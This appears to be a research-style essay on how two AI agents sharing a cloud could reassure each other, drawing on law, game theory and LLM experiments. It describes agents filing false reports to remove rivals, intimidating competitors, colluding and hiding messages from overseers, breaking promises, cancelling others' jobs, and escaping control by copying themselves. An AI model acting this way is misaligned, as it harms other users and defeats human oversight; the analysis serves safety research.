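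Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that law could make a difference to conflicts involving advanced AI. AI companies, their users and the police all act within a domestic legal system, whereas realists think that states obey international law only when it suits them, because no world government enforces it. Another objection comes from the law professor Robert Ellickson, who found that close-knit neighbours settle disputes through custom and reputation, with little help from courts. Salib and Goldstein accept this for small communities but expect formal rules to matter much more when strangers make complicated deals, as agents from many developers would. Even if law could not change anyone's payoffs, it could help the players in a stag hunt expect peace from each other.

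### What the owner and the provider can do

The wholesaler could start by capping A's mandate, the set of things A may do on its behalf. For example, A might be free to rent 25 spare machines but need a person's approval for more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends explicit approval from the principal before an agent commits to an irreversible or high-value transaction. This approval mainly protects the owner, but a cap that B can see protects B too. If the provider enforces the cap as a quota on A's account, B doesn't have to trust A to obey it.

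If the offence-defence balance, R, is below 1, no division of general-purpose machines makes both agents safe, so caps alone are not enough. The provider would also have to restrict what the machines can do, for instance by blocking connections between the two agents' accounts.

The provider could also remove A's reason for hoarding by keeping a shared reserve. Suppose A and B each have an independent 10% chance of needing 25 extra machines in any month. If each keeps its own reserve, 50 machines usually stand idle. If the provider keeps 25 for whichever agent needs them, the reserve falls short only when both need them, which happens in 1% of months. In practice the reserve would have to be larger, because a regional outage would hit both agents at once. The provider would also need a published rule about which agent gets machines first, or the agents would race to claim them.

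The provider may not be neutral, because it may want to please its larger customer or sell agents of its own. If it kept forfeited deposits, it would also profit from finding violations. It would be better if a bank or escrow firm held the deposits and the provider only supplied evidence.

### Identity and liability

B's owner can't sue if it doesn't know whose agent did the damage. *Positive Alignment* (2026) compares registering agents to giving people surnames and citizenship, which once made it easier to trade with them and tax them. Registered agents could take part in contracts, obtain finance and be responsible for what they do. The paper describes two ways to arrange that responsibility. Under strict liability, the developer or owner pays for the harm an agent does, even if its behaviour was hard to predict. Under a personhood model, agents might own resources and use them to meet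 their own obligations.

Strict liability suits A and B better for now. Under current law an AI system is property, with no rights or duties of its own, so B could not sue A for breaking a promise. In the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib points out that an owner could legally empty a cryptocurrency wallet kept by their AI. The wholesaler and the drug company should therefore sign any agreement themselves. As *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends, they could define acceptable behaviour, name an arbitrator, settle what counts as evidence and allow a period for cancelling large commitments.

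Ordinary damages would do little to ease B's fear of what A is preparing. If A collects exploits but never uses them, it has harmed nobody and its owner owes nothing. Salib and Goldstein face the same problem with the duties they would impose on future AIs, and they suggest basing the penalty on how far a violation helped the AI become ungovernable rather than on the harm done so far. The two owners could agree on a fixed payment for exceeding a cap. But a court might refuse to enforce a very large payment, since a New York court held in 1977 that agreed damages must be reasonably proportional to the loss.

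### Who can make a promise for an agent

Suppose A promises to leave B's jobs alone until the end of June, but the wholesaler can cancel the promise with one instruction. B has to trust both of them. If B thinks there is a 0.9 chance that A will keep its word and an independent 0.6 chance that the wholesaler will let it, the chance of restraint is only 0.54, barely above the 0.5 that B needs to hold back. If the wholesaler signs the promise too, it has something to lose by overriding A.

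Other people may also try to cancel the promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested how models handle this in a simulated workplace. It argues that the right to release an agent from a promise should belong to the person the promise was made to, even if someone else is more senior. Models often got this wrong. Smaller ones kept promises after the recipient had released them, while larger ones, and those that reasoned before answering, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models took up a promise again when a bystander told them to.

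The models stopped deferring too much when they were given the rule. An agent can also keep its own record of what it has promised and to whom. The workplace was scripted and most of the test runs used a single sample, so the results may not carry over to A. But if A is one of the larger models, B should ask whether a third agent could persuade A to break its promise.

An agent that ignored its owner to keep a promise would be dangerous in another way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists threats, extortion and mistaken commitments among the problems that come with the power to commit, and suggests research on limiting that power and keeping humans involved. A and B could avoid much of this difficulty by treating instructions to do less differently from instructions to do more. The wholesaler could stop A, shut it down or shrink its reserve at any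 time. It would need B to release A from the promise only if it wanted A to do something the promise forbids.

### What a published specification promises

Developers also make promises about their models in a *model specification* or *constitution*, a document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. *Positive Alignment* describes a move from opaque internal policies to public, numbered versions that work as "living social contracts". If the specification for A's model rules out disabling other agents, that rule covers every copy of the model, whoever is using it, whereas the wholesaler's contract covers only A.

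Such a document is weak evidence by itself, because an expansionist developer could publish the same text. Suppose nine in ten defensive developers and eight in ten expansionist ones would include the clause. Finding it would then raise B's trust from 0.45 to only about 0.48. The developer may also fail to train the model to follow the document, or rewrite the document next month.

A developer's published rules for its model are stronger evidence if breaking them would hurt the developer. The developer could promise 30 days' notice of any change and agree to pay agents' owners for breaches. If six in ten defensive developers would accept those terms and only one in ten expansionist developers would, B's trust rises to about 0.83. Numbered versions also let outsiders see what changed and test whether the current model conforms.

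Two developers' specifications can conflict even if both are honest, because one developer may regard locking an intruder's account as defence while the other regards it as attack. The SIPRI essay therefore proposes a shared "social contract" of norms for how agents treat each other, along with neutral test environments where models from different laboratories can interact. It suggests that the International Telecommunication Union, the network of AI safety institutes and the industry's Frontier Model Forum could coordinate the testing.

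### When agents use the rules as weapons

Shared rules depend on somebody reporting violations, and a rival has its own reasons to report. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied this with 15-round simulations in which language-model agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbot services, or fished in a shared lake. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and if the system removed an agent, it earned nothing afterwards.

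Half of the agents in each run were bad actors. The researchers made some by fine-tuning a model on up to 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They made others with prompts of three strengths, from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit hint to get rivals removed by reporting them.

The simplest rule removed any agent that another agent reported. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned bad actors filed many false reports, and the rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, these agents mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt think this was strategic, since removing a rival that overfishes protects the stock, whereas a marketer gains from the removal of any competitor. Agents with the mildest aggressive prompt were less selective, and their false reports removed most of the fishing fleet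 within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five rules. The scores below measure how well each rule removed violators while sparing everyone else. A score of 1 is equivalent to removing agents at random, and higher is better. The first three columns cover fine-tuned bad actors, and the last gives each rule's lowest score across all 12 combinations of setting and bad actor.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
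|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove the reporter if the report is false | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Weight reports by the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Removing false reporters worked very well against chatbot agents with the explicit hint, scoring 6.83, but it also removed honest agents that had made one mistake. The last rule came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. It gives each agent a reputation of

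(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of its reports that proved accurate, f is the number that proved false, and k sets the penalty. The system checks a reported agent once its accusers' reputations add up to 2/3, which is also where every agent starts. With k at 3, an agent with four accurate and four false reports has a reputation of 0.16, so it would take five reports of that weight to trigger a check. If false reports counted no more than accurate ones, its reputation would be 0.55.

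This could penalize a nervous but honest B heavily. A single false alarm at the start would halve its reputation to 1/3, and it would then need six accurate reports before its word alone could trigger a check again. Ye and Steinhardt sorted agents into good and bad, so their study provides little evidence about agents that are merely frightened.

The results matter for A and B because B would gain machines if the provider suspended A, whether or not A had broken a rule. If any report were enough to suspend an agent, A and B could each disable the other with one message, and R would be close to zero. In the study, a few bad actors also used private messages to intimidate competitors, recruit others to report a third agent, or threaten a report as leverage. Ye and Steinhardt give these only as examples and did not test remedies. Checking reports carefully should weaken the last kind of threat,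 since an agent has little reason to fear a false report that will fail.

### Could contracts keep the peace between two AIs?

Salib and Goldstein's main argument is about humans and future AIs with roughly human abilities and goals of their own. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. A contract not to fight would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

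One proposed remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that humans and AIs can trade. Courts can enforce a small exchange, such as some computing power for a new vaccine. If each side gains 3 from every trade, then after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side does best by keeping the peace if it expects the other to do the same, so peace can last but is not guaranteed.

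The argument depends on trade continuing for a very long time. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more trades. But if each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. A 1-in-1,000 chance that each trade will be the last similarly limits the expected total to about 3,000. Larger gains from each trade would relax the condition.

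The model treats all AIs as a single player, so it does not directly cover A and B. Salib and Goldstein note, however, that rival groups of people could each build an AI that serves that group's interests, and that these AIs would then conflict. Hammond and colleagues likewise warn that aligning each agent with its owner does not prevent conflict when the owners' interests diverge.

In one respect, the argument works better for A and B than for humanity and AI. If A wrecks B, the courts, the provider and the drug company still exist. The owners can therefore sign and enforce a promise not to fight, the contract that Salib and Goldstein rule out, without any new rights for AIs. This holds unless the agents become strong enough to threaten the courts.

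The gains from trade may be less secure. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by hiring others. In the podcast, Salib imagines a tax lawyer who bills $2,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still saves $700 by paying a slower preparer $300. A and B could gain by lending each other machines at different times of the month. But if A could rent another copy of B's model, it would lose little by destroying B. Humans are harder to replace this way, at least while they can do work that AIs would pay for.

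A must also have something to lose by ending the trade. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that property rights make sense for AIs whose desires persist across contexts, not for current models such as Claude 4.5 Opus. If A's goals change with every new instruction, the wholesaler, rather than A, has a stake in next year's trade.

Trade can also make a later fight worse. Salib's interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried that an AI might take its payment in processors and use them to prepare for war before doing its part of the deal. Salib thought people should be "medium worried" about this. B would run the same risk by lending machines to A, so it should have the provider block any use of them against B's systems. Salib also agreed that if both sides can foresee a date when trade will stop being worthwhile, they may fight now.

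### Where the authorities run out

These remedies are strongest when the agents share a provider and their owners are subject to the same courts. If the owners are in rival countries, the drug company might win its case at home but never collect the money. Strict rules in one country may also lead developers to move elsewhere, which Salib considers a likely response to some versions of his proposal.

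The owner may itself be expansionist. If the wholesaler wants B's machines, B gets no protection from a cap that the wholesaler can raise or from an agent that obeys the wholesaler perfectly. The provider's quota still helps, unless the principals are states with their own data centres. In the SIPRI essay's scenario of duelling cyber agents, the principals are two governments, so the theory about states applies again with little change.

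An agent might also escape its owner's control, for example by copying itself to machines nobody is watching. There would then be no account to freeze, and its former owner might be unable to stop it. Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of punishment do little to deter an AI that expects its owner to shut it down anyway. They want AIs to own property partly so that courts have something to take away. That might deter an agent that wants to keep trading, but it is unlikely to deter one that could steal what it wants.

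Courts and arbitrators are slow, too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that contesting or unwinding an agreement works "only at human speed", while A could delete B's files in seconds. The provider could automatically block all actions between two agents as soon as either reports an attack. An arbitrator could review the evidence the next day and leave any claim for damages to a court. The block should not affect A's deliveries or rented machines, or B could gain by filing a false report.

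### Keeping reassurance from becoming collusion

A and B could also use the channel they reassure each other through to make deals at everyone else's expense. Hammond and colleagues define collusion as cooperation in competitive settings, such as markets, where people do not want agents to cooperate. If A and B promise not to bid for each other's machines, they have less to fear from each other, but the provider loses revenue. In Ye and Steinhardt's fishery, some bad actors proposed secretly overfishing together. The SIPRI essay mentions reports of two AI systems that developed a language most people could not follow, and warns that interacting agents might learn to bypass their developers' safeguards.

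Restricting the agents to a list of fixed statements would leave less room for hidden messages. Choosing one of 16 statements conveys four bits of information, so a thousand messages a day could still carry 500 bytes, or about a paragraph of text. One message a day could carry only four bits, but two agents need just one bit to signal "bid low this month", so somebody also has to watch what they do.

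The owners should be able to read what their own agents promise, because they will have to honour the promises and pay for any breach. An independent auditor should also be able to see both sides of the exchange, because the wholesaler and the drug company might both welcome a secret deal that lowered their cloud bills.

The auditor could confirm that A's reserve is within its cap without disclosing where the backups are, so A wouldn't have to tell B everything. Salib and Goldstein oppose comprehensive privacy rights for AIs, because an AI could use privacy to develop dangerous capabilities in secret, and because two sides that can't judge each other's strength find it harder to compromise. That is a reason for A and B to allow inspection of their promises and the size of their reserves.

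## How language-model agents behave in security dilemmas

A can simply tell B that it means no harm. Game theorists call such statements *cheap talk* because making them requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. An expansionist A could say the same thing, but theorists have found cases where cheap talk still works, and researchers have begun to test it on language models.

### When cheap talk can work

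*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two countries that decide simultaneously whether to buy new weapons. Nearly every kind of country would prefer that neither did, but a few kinds would arm no matter what. Fear of those few can lead other kinds to arm too, until an arms race is certain. If the countries can exchange messages first, and the aggressive kinds are rare enough, the chance of an arms race can fall almost to zero.

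This works because countries want different things from the exchange. In a simplified version, a very tough country always arms, and a normal country arms only if it is almost sure that the other will. A fairly tough country wants to match the other, so it cares most about knowing what the other will do. All three would like the other to stay unarmed. But the fairly tough country sends a hostile message because this removes its doubt, even though it makes the other more likely to arm. The normal and very tough countries send peaceful messages. If both messages are peaceful, each country knows that the other is not fairly tough. Very tough countries are rare, so a normal country can then stay unarmed.

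This result does little to help A and B, because it requires aggressors to be very rare, and at a trust of 0.45 B thinks A is more likely than not to be expansionist. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk doesn't help if each side is known to prefer striking regardless of what the other does.

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion by changing what the countries are uncertain about. Neither country doubts the other's character, but each estimates the offence-defence balance with a slight error. Both do best to attack if offence has the advantage, but if defence does, they are in a stag hunt, where both prefer peace.

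Suppose each country holds back only if there is at least a 60% chance that the other will too. If there were a lowest reading at which a country would hold back, a country with exactly that reading would see a 50% chance that the other's reading was lower and that the other would therefore strike. A 50% chance of restraint is not enough, so this country would strike as well. No such lowest reading can exist, so neither country ever holds back, even when both readings are so high that each country is certain that both would return restraint.

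Acharya and Ramsay then let the countries talk. They prove that talk changes nothing if only one side can speak and has a finite list of messages, or if each side has two possible messages and peace is only slightly better than a successful attack. A country that plans to strike because its reading is a little too low still wants the other to hold back, so it sends whatever message a peaceful country would. They do not prove this for every form of talk, and they suspect that costly signals would often work.

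The argument depends on each country needing more than an even chance that the other will show restraint. A and B need exactly an even chance, so they are on the borderline. The backups that lowered their threshold to one third would move them to the safe side, where peace can survive small doubts about the balance. Such backups may do more for peace than any message A could write to B.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) finds that talk can convey more when a threatened state has options besides fighting or backing down, such as arming or changing its alliances. In that model, an adversary's cheap talk can affect what others believe about its intentions.

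### Attack or do nothing

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a repeated security dilemma. In each period, two agents chose simultaneously between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. If neither attacked, it ended after ten periods, but the agents did not know how many periods there would be.

Chupilkin compared this baseline with three variations. One had three agents, another told the agents there would be exactly ten periods, and the third let them send each other messages. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played every version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in war. Some entries are calculated from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

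| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 96.3 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 85 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 | 75 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 32.5 |
| All models | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 | 72.2 |

The choice of model mattered more than most of the changes to the rules. B could predict almost nothing about A's behavior from the mere fact that A was a language model.

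Only a known end led every model to war in every game. Of these 80 wars, 60 began in the first period. Gemini reasoned backwards from period ten, the last, and concluded that it should attack at once. Automatic renewal is meant to prevent this unravelling.

A third agent makes restraint harder because one attacker is enough to end the peace. An agent that holds back only if peace is at least 50% likely must now believe that each of the other two is at least 71% likely to hold back, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. In 33 of the 65 wars with three agents, all three attacked at once.

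### Nobody in the game was defensive

Chupilkin's prompt ranks attacking a peaceful partner as the best outcome for an agent, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. An expansionist agent would rank them the same way. The game therefore tests whether talk can restrain agents that would all gain by striking first. It has no defensive agents who need to recognise each other, and no hidden types for a message to reveal.

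Repetition complicates this, because the prompt does not specify whether payoffs add up over the periods. Sonnet assumed that they did. It described attacking as giving up "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes" for one good result. With the expansionist payoffs used for A and B, a successful strike is worth 1 and ends the game, while mutual restraint is worth 2/3 in every period. If each period counts for δ times as much as the one before, and the other agent always holds back, restraint is worth

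(2/3) / (1 − δ),

which is at least 1 whenever δ is 1/3 or more. On Sonnet's reading, then, even an expansionist agent may do best to keep a peaceful partner, and the game becomes a stag hunt. GPT-5 concentrated on the danger in the first period and wrote that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". The two models may have differed in how they understood the rules as much as in how far they trusted their partners.

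### Peace before the first message

Fewer games ended in war when agents could send messages (34 of 80) than when they could not (52 of 80). But each agent wrote its message at the same time as it chose its action, and its partner could read the message only in the next period. Of the 34 wars in games with messages, 33 began in the first period, before either agent had read anything.

In the baseline, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period. Games with messages had 18 fewer first-period wars, which accounts for the entire reduction. Of the games still at peace after the first period, only one of 29 in the baseline and one of 47 with messages ended in war.

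The reduction cannot have come from anything an agent read. Merely writing a message was not the difference either, because the models also filled in a message field in the baseline, where nobody else saw it. Unless the reduction was chance, it must have come from something about being told that there was a channel. An agent may have expected a partner that could talk to be friendlier, or may have wanted to act in keeping with the promise it was about to make. The mention of messages may also have suggested to the models that the game was about cooperation. These explanations are hard to separate because Chupilkin's annex includes only the baseline prompt.

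If the effect holds up, a cloud provider might prevent some first strikes just by announcing that agents can contact each other. But the benefit varied widely between models. The number of games in which GPT-5 Mini went to war fell from 15 out of 20 to 6, while for GPT-5 it fell only from 19 to 18.

Peaceful agents were also no safer with messages. The number of wars in which both sides attacked fell from 27 to 7, but the number in which one side attacked a partner that was doing nothing went from 25 to 27. If B had relied on the messages and held back, its chance of being attacked would have been about the same as without them.

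Some of the messages were inventive. In one game, a GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce any attack one round ahead, so that neither had to fear a surprise. Under these payoffs, an agent that announced its attack would get its third-best outcome instead of its best, so the rule would need enforcement. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It found that frontier models easily break public promises out of self-interest.

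### Fear and greed

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger set of tests that includes genuine stag hunts. It tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one scenario, two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. The payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma in 490 scenarios and a stag hunt in 317.

An agent may attack out of greed in a prisoner's dilemma, but its main reason to attack in a stag hunt is fear. Two copies of a model both cooperated in 57% of stag hunts and 47% of prisoner's dilemmas, a much smaller difference than one might expect.

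| Model | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas | Cooperation in stag hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |

Claude 4.5 Opus almost always cooperated even when it could have gained by defecting, yet it took the safe option in three stag hunts out of ten. Its caution seems to reflect doubt about its partner rather than a lack of goodwill, and reassurance is meant to reduce such doubt. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, usually cooperated when cooperation benefited it and seldom otherwise, so B could reassure it in a stag hunt but would need some form of deterrence in a prisoner's dilemma. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of game used different stories.

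The wording of the prompts made a large difference. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit numbers to the stories, the models chose the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often in prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken. When they removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas, the models defected about 91% of the time. Chupilkin's prompt, which gives a ranking but no story, may therefore have produced more war than a realistic description would have.

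Cobben and colleagues also added non-binding messages, contracts and a trusted mediator through changes to the prompts. The mediator, who privately recommends an action to each side, helped most, raising the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62%. In the game of chicken, where each side wants the other to give way and a collision is worst for both, messages raised the share of collisions from 6% to 26%, and contracts raised it to 38%. Models often went straight ahead after a message saying that the other side would give way. A promise of restraint by A in that kind of dispute may therefore encourage B to push harder.

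### Pairing models from different developers

Chupilkin ran 20 games for each model in each version, which implies that every game paired copies of the same model. A and B come from different developers, and a model that is peaceful with its copies may not be peaceful with a different model. If two copies of GPT-5 choose independently, and at least one attacks in 95% of games, each must attack about 78% of the time. A Sonnet agent that never attacks would then have peaceful games against its copies but be attacked in about 78% of its games against GPT-5.

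When Cobben and colleagues had different models play each other, the share of best joint outcomes was on average 6 points lower than when models played copies of themselves, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. A developer that tests its agent only against copies will therefore tend to overestimate how safe it is for the agent to hold back.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*, all the models cooperated much more when every player was an AI agent. OpenAI's model kept cooperating even when others punished it, while Gemini looked for openings to exploit. But in Chupilkin's games, GPT-5, also from OpenAI, was the most warlike of the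 four models. B should therefore not infer much about A from who developed it or from how an earlier model behaved.

A short test of A itself may be more useful. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, studied more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. Using five to ten sample scenarios per model, they could predict about half of the variation in that model's behaviour in other scenarios. The same instruction to be "rational" moved different families of models in opposite directions, so B would have to test A with the instructions that A actually uses.

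### Agents that expect to think alike

Two expansionist agents might still cooperate if each expects the other to reach the same decision. Suppose both are holding back and A considers striking. If there is a probability b that B will make the same switch, striking is worth

b × 1/3 + (1 − b) × 1 = 1 − 2b/3.

Holding back is worth 2/3, so A should hold back if b is at least one half. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning, because A's choice does not cause B's. Under evidential decision theory, A treats its own choice as evidence of what B will do. An agent that follows causal decision theory ignores that evidence and would strike even against an exact copy of itself.

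Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how models respond to such similarity. They told each of nine models that it was about to play a prisoner's dilemma against an agent with a given similarity score, from 0% to 100%. When given no score, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. As the score rose, six models went from never cooperating to always cooperating, completing the change between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80% and not at all at 100%. These rates come from only ten samples per score.

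Za and colleagues found that a model cooperated as much with a stranger whose decisions matched its own as with a copy of itself. A and B would therefore not need the same developer to cooperate, only good evidence that they decide alike.

The models were poor judges of that evidence. Kundu and colleagues told them that some of the similarity scores came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses, but Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the scores were high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised these scores as noise, though even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. When models read each other's answers and reasoning instead, they nearly always judged themselves very similar, even on hard exam questions where their answers mostly differed. An expansionist A could exploit this by showing B a meaningless score or by writing its reasoning in B's style.

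A genuine score would not show A's type either. Two expansionist agents with a score of 95% may leave each other alone and still attack a third agent that reasons differently. Kundu and colleagues also warn that similar agents may collude against their users or other people. In stag hunts, the models' behaviour changed mostly when the scores were low, so a high score may not make defensive agents much more restrained.

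### Sharing a budget

Payoff games leave out most of what A and B do. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave agents real tools and shared resources, and compared teams in which each user had a separate agent against a single coordinator that served all users. It tested newer models than Chupilkin did, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

One of the four settings resembles the cloud that A and B share. Four to sixteen researchers each have an agent, and the agents share an overnight budget for running AI jobs that is too small for all of them. Any agent can shrink or cancel another's jobs. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 7% of the best possible value without messages and 30% when they could send them. A single Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64%.

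GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. In the dilemma between A and B, each of these acts would count as a strike. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent that cancels B's job may have judged another job more important, so the cancellation is weaker evidence of hostility than B might think. B suffers the same loss either way, though, and might retaliate out of fear.

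As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%, so much of the waste had nothing to do with aggression. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results at every team size. If A and B have this kind of problem, signals of good intentions won't fix it, but a provider that sets priorities might.

The timing of messages can also matter. In another setting, agents jointly filled a food order or booked accommodation, and one user had a particular request. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in time in nearly every run, but had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. The request was met in 56% to 68% of runs where the agent had seen it by then, and in 19% to 36% of runs where it had not.

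Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the final order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of the Opus 5 cases succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. A provider could do the same for A and B by refusing any command that affects another customer's jobs until the agent has opened that customer's messages.

Agents do not always perform better when they can message each other. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message each other booked urgent patients successfully 81% of the time, compared with 70% for agents that could. Both groups had access to shared patient notes. A record that everyone can see, such as a provider's published list of reserves, may partly replace private messages.

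B would also have reason to doubt what it reads. In more than half of the food and travel runs, Claude agents made at least one claim about a person that their information did not support. A Claude model identified these claims, and nobody checked its judgments against human judgments. Paliskara and colleagues did not give any agent a hidden wish to harm the others, so their results are more about poor coordination than mistrust.

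### Wargames and how to calm them

The best-known early warning about language models and conflict came from a 2024 wargame experiment by Rivera and colleagues, described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025). In each run, a single language model played eight imaginary nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated, often suddenly, and built up arms. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, which are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

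Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral scenario to test whether users could prevent this. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored each nation's actions by how much they escalated the conflict. The average score was 6.37.

| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
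| Make the model's output much less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Knowing the theory of escalation helped much less than an instruction to think about avoiding it. A's owner could easily add a similar instruction, but it would not reassure B without some form of attestation, because B cannot see A's instructions and the owner could delete this one just as easily.

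Even in the calmest version, escalation was higher at the end than at the start. Elbaum and Panter used one model and ten runs for each change. They did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation that surrendered everything would have scored very well. To be useful to A and B, an instruction would have to reduce needless strikes without making either agent easy to exploit.

### An experiment on reassurance

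None of these studies tests whether a defensive agent can convince another that it is defensive. No one seems to have given language-model agents from different developers hidden types and a costly signal to reveal them. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) comes close. Its agents have hidden personas and exchange free messages over 30 rounds, and one action in ten flips at random, so an honest agent sometimes has to explain an action it didn't choose. But all the agents run on the same Gemma model, and sending messages doesn't reduce their payoffs.

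The human experiment by Yoder and Haynes could be adapted for language-model agents. Each agent would learn its own type, its payoffs from the game between A and B, and the true probability that its partner is defensive. That probability would be set at 0.45, so that defensive agents should strike unless something reassures them. The agents could then signal before making a single choice to hold back or strike.

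If a signal convinces a defensive partner to hold back, the sender gets 1 instead of the 1/3 that it would get in a fight. This is true of both types, since a defensive sender then enjoys peace and an expansionist one strikes successfully. The chance of meeting a defensive partner is 0.45, so being believed is worth

0.45 × 2/3 = 0.3

to either type. A signal can separate them if it costs a defensive agent less than 0.3 and an expansionist agent more. That suggests five versions of the experiment.

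| Version | Cost to a defensive agent | Cost to an expansionist agent | What two defensive agents should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | – | – | Strike |
| Message that arrives after the choice | 0 | 0 | Strike |
| Message that arrives before the choice | 0 | 0 | Strike |
| Signal with equal costs | 0.1 | 0.1 | Strike |
| Signal with unequal costs | 0.1 | 0.5 | Hold back |

The late message would show whether announcing a channel was enough to produce Chupilkin's result. The signal that requires the same sacrifice from every sender would show whether agents consider who could bear to send a signal or respond to any sacrifice. Everyone could still strike in all five versions, so the last row lists outcomes the signal makes possible but doesn't guarantee.

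Restraint alone would be a poor measure of success. If messages persuaded every defensive agent to hold back, each would average 0.45, less than the 0.48 it could get by striking a partner that had also been persuaded. The researchers should therefore also count how often expansionist agents exploit agents that believe them.

They should also ask each agent, before it acts, how likely its partner is to be defensive. If nine in ten defensive agents and one in ten expansionist agents send the signal, an agent that receives it should answer 0.88. An agent that answers 0.5 has failed to understand the signal, while one that answers 0.88 and still strikes has understood it but is too cautious, and the two problems need different remedies.

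If agents' types were drawn at random, about a fifth of the games would pair two defensive agents. About 500 games would therefore supply 100 such pairs, enough to estimate their rate of restraint to within about ten percentage points. Models from four developers can form ten pairings, of which four match a model with a copy of itself and six match models from different developers. Testing five versions of each pairing, with 500 games per version, would take 25,000 games, or about 100,000 decisions, half as many as Za and colleagues analysed.

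The earlier studies suggest some precautions. The prompt should state exactly how payoffs add up, and the software should confirm that each agent can see the signal before it chooses. Half of the games should use a story about a shared cloud and half should give only the numbers, because wording alone can change how often models cooperate.

An agent that learns its type from a prompt is following an instruction, which may differ from having its own aim. Researchers could repeat the test with models trained to be defensive or expansionist, much as the study of false reports trained its bad actors. They could then run the test in a working cloud like the one in *Worse Together*, where striking means cancelling another agent's jobs and the signal is a real restriction on the sender's account.
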